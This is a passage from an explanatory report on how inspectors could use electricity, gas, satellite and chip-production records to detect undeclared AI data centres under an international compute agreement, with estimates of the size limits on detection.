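EIA then tried to require mining companies to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. EIA has since begun surveying data centres. The mining case suggests that limits on legal authority can hinder such a survey as much as measurement problems do, at least where companies can challenge it in court.

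### Sites that make their own electricity

A grid meter records only electricity drawn from the grid. If a data centre takes 50 MW from the utility and generates another 100 MW with its own gas turbines, the meter does not record two thirds of its power use.

Most on-site generators at data centres are for emergencies, usually diesel engines that start when the grid fails. An air permit lists how many engines the operator may install and their size. Suppose a permit allows forty 3 MW engines, and the operator keeps one in five as a spare. The other 32 could supply 96 MW, which is a rough estimate of the site's intended load. The estimate will be too low if the operator lets some computers shut down in a power cut, which is reasonable for training runs that can resume from a saved copy.

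A version of Senate Bill 6 published by the Texas Legislature requires large customers to tell their utility about backup generators that can serve at least half of the site's demand. The utility then passes the information to the grid operator.

A site that generates all its own electricity may never appear in grid records. ERCOT explains in its announcement of the Batch Zero rules that a facility with no grid connection would generally not be subject to the connection process, though it may still have to register with the state utility commission.

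xAI, now SpaceXAI, offered a well-documented example of mixed supply at its first data centre in Memphis. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority had approved 150 MW of grid power for the site. In early 2025 xAI said it had 200,000 AI chips there. If they were all H100s, they would have needed about 306 MW at full power, twice the approved grid supply. An inspector with only the meter and the declaration would have suspected that the company was exaggerating.

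Gas turbines could explain the gap. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. xAI had applied for a permit for 15. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images then showed heat coming from 33. xAI maintained that temporary turbines did not need a permit in their first year. The permit file was therefore a much less accurate record of the site's power supply than the photographs were.

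Gas deliveries would have provided a stronger check. At full power and 35 percent efficiency, 420 MW of turbines burn 4,320 GJ of gas and emit about 240 tonnes of carbon dioxide every hour. A gas supplier has billing records for such deliveries, just as a coal supplier does. The thermal images showed that the turbines were hot, but a gas meter could show how heavily they had been used over a whole month.

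Estimating electricity output from gas deliveries adds its own error. A delivery of 1,000 GJ an hour could produce 78 MW in small turbines that are 28 percent efficient, or 117 MW in generators that are 42 percent efficient. An inspector who knows the make of the generators can narrow this range, and a meter on their output would remove it.

Gas records can reveal fairly small generating sites. American gas distributors give EPA lists of large customers, starting with those whose gas use emits about 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A site generating at 35 percent efficiency would reach that threshold by running at a little under 5 MW all year. The lists would miss a site that buys gas directly from a long-distance pipeline, and EPA's proposed cuts would end the lists.

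### Undeclared sites and the national electricity balance

An operator that declares a site tells the inspector which records to look at. For undeclared sites, the inspector has to search. National electricity statistics might seem a good place to start, because they resemble the calculation of apparent consumption for fuel:

residual = generation + imports − exports − metered use − estimated losses

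Losses are the electricity that turns into heat in power lines and transformers. Nobody meters them directly, so statisticians either estimate them or calculate them as supply minus sales. In the second case, the residual (supply minus sales and losses) is zero by definition, so it can't be used as a check.

If a country supplies 300 TWh a year, about as much as the United Kingdom, and loses 7 percent of it, the losses are 21 TWh. If the estimate of those losses has an error of 10 percent, the residual has a standard deviation of 2.1 TWh. With the 5 percent false-alarm rate used earlier, missing electricity would have to exceed 5.2 TWh for a test to detect it four times in five. That is a constant load of about 600 MW, enough for 390,000 H100s. A single 10 MW site uses 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.03 percent of the country's supply.

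An undeclared data centre with an ordinary electricity account would also be missing from the balance's residual, because its consumption is counted as metered use. The residual contains only unmetered electricity, such as stolen power. A site with its own generators may be absent from both sides of the calculation if the statistics office does not know about them.

A local balance is more sensitive. If a substation delivers 50 MW and the meters of its known customers add up to 40 MW, the missing 10 MW is a fifth of the total and far above normal losses. Customs records can check a country's only large coal user for the same reason: its use is a large share of the total. But a local balance, too, finds only unmetered power, so an inspector looking for a data centre that pays for its electricity has to go through the utility's accounts.

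### Why the search gets harder below 10 MW

Data centres tend to draw high, steady power day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less at night. An inspector could ask a utility to list every customer with this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well such a search would work for sites of different sizes.

| AI capacity, H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres worldwide above that power | Other customers with similar loads |
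|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of medium-sized businesses in the US alone |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate, which probably leaves out many private and Chinese data centres. They still show why inspecting large customers is more practical. Inspectors could visit a few hundred 10 MW customers in a large country over a year or two, but not every business that uses as much electricity as a hundred H100s.

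Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres of about 10 MW are mostly detectable and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They base the 10 MW limit on satellite images rather than electricity records. As they acknowledge, it rests on a single analysis, which used a program written by Joshua Clymer to classify buildings in the images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails.

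Cooling needs give a physical reason to expect a limit of this kind. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found at much larger buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

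Electricity records and images work better together because they fail for different reasons. A paper mill has a steady load like a data centre's, but it looks different from above. If a utility's records produced 500 candidates and images ruled out 450, inspectors would have 50 sites left to visit. Images would help less with 1 MW data centres, which can look like any other commercial building.

Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on the agreement. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban groups of chips faster than about 10,000 H100s in one case and 100,000 in the other, if the limits refer to 16-bit calculations. Sites that large should mostly be detectable. The same two proposals would require licences for groups starting at about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and a third would monitor anything above 16. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kW,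 which is too little for any search of electricity accounts to detect.

Better chips also let more computing fit under the limit. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha data centre will have about 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt by late 2028. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 MW, less than half the power Koopmanschap and Barten assume. Under an agreement with a fixed computing threshold, inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

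Scher and Thiergart warn that several small sites, each with around 5,000 chips, might jointly carry out a large training run. Five thousand H100s need less than 8 MW. This is one reason they expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if they were deliberately concealed.

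### Chips with a known owner but no known address

Epoch AI has tried to find the world's largest AI data centres from public evidence. It looks for candidates in news reports and company documents, then confirms the details with permits and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites in its catalogue house about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15 percent.

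A separate Epoch AI estimate traces 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. The catalogue covers only very large sites, and a cloud company may spread its other chips over dozens of buildings that nobody has tried to list. The gap between 15 and 78 percent therefore does not mean that most chips are hidden. An inspector could ask a known owner where its chips are, but could not do this for chips whose owner is unknown.

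Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

A million H100s would need about 1,500 MW. A single site that size would be among the largest data centres on Earth and very hard to miss, but the same chips could be spread across 150 sites of 10 MW or 1,500 sites of 1 MW. The bound is therefore more useful for estimating how much could be missing than for judging how hard it would be to find.

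This is a mass balance for chips, and it has the same weakness as the one for plutonium. If the estimate of 20.2 million is off by 5 percent, the error is about a million chips, as large as the residual. Exact production records would help much more than a better search for buildings. Collecting them is feasible because very few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and that only three make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory, but they would still have to find the millions already sold.

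### Private records and state-owned utilities

Most of the useful records are confidential. Hourly electricity readings can reveal when a company expands or how busy its computers are, so utilities do not normally publish them for individual customers. Ireland's statistics office publishes totals, and the EU publishes combined figures from its database. ERCOT plans to name the data centres that do not answer its separate questionnaire on community impact, but only in a confidential version of its report.

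Inspectors can't check one company's declaration against a regional total. If a region's data centres used 500 MW and five operators together declared chips that would need 450 MW, an outsider could not tell whether one operator had left out 50 MW or several sites had poor cooling. Inspectors need the individual readings, under rules that protect the data. The utility could disclose only the customers with a steady load above an agreed size, which would keep other customers' records private.

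Domestic regulators can often get utility and grid-connection records by law, but international inspectors depend on governments for them, and a government may own the utility. Two state-owned companies run almost all of China's grid. In the United States, the federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplied xAI's site in Memphis. Under an agreement between states, the party that declares the chips could therefore also control the meter used to check its declaration. Fuel records can have the same weakness if a power station buys coal from a sister company.

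Even a private utility may have to obey a government that orders it to withhold or change a reading. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see the need for utilities' cooperation as a serious limit on power monitoring between rivals. Satellite images don't require permission, so they are more useful for a first search, even though they can't measure electricity use.

An agreement could let inspectors install their own sealed meters at declared sites, as discussed in the previous section, and compare their readings with the utility's. A persistent difference would cast doubt on that utility's records elsewhere. This would not help at undeclared sites, where the inspectors would have no meters, but someone who worked on such a site, such as an electrician, could reveal it without the utility's cooperation. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting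 for the chips in known ones, and suggest that whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies could contribute to both.
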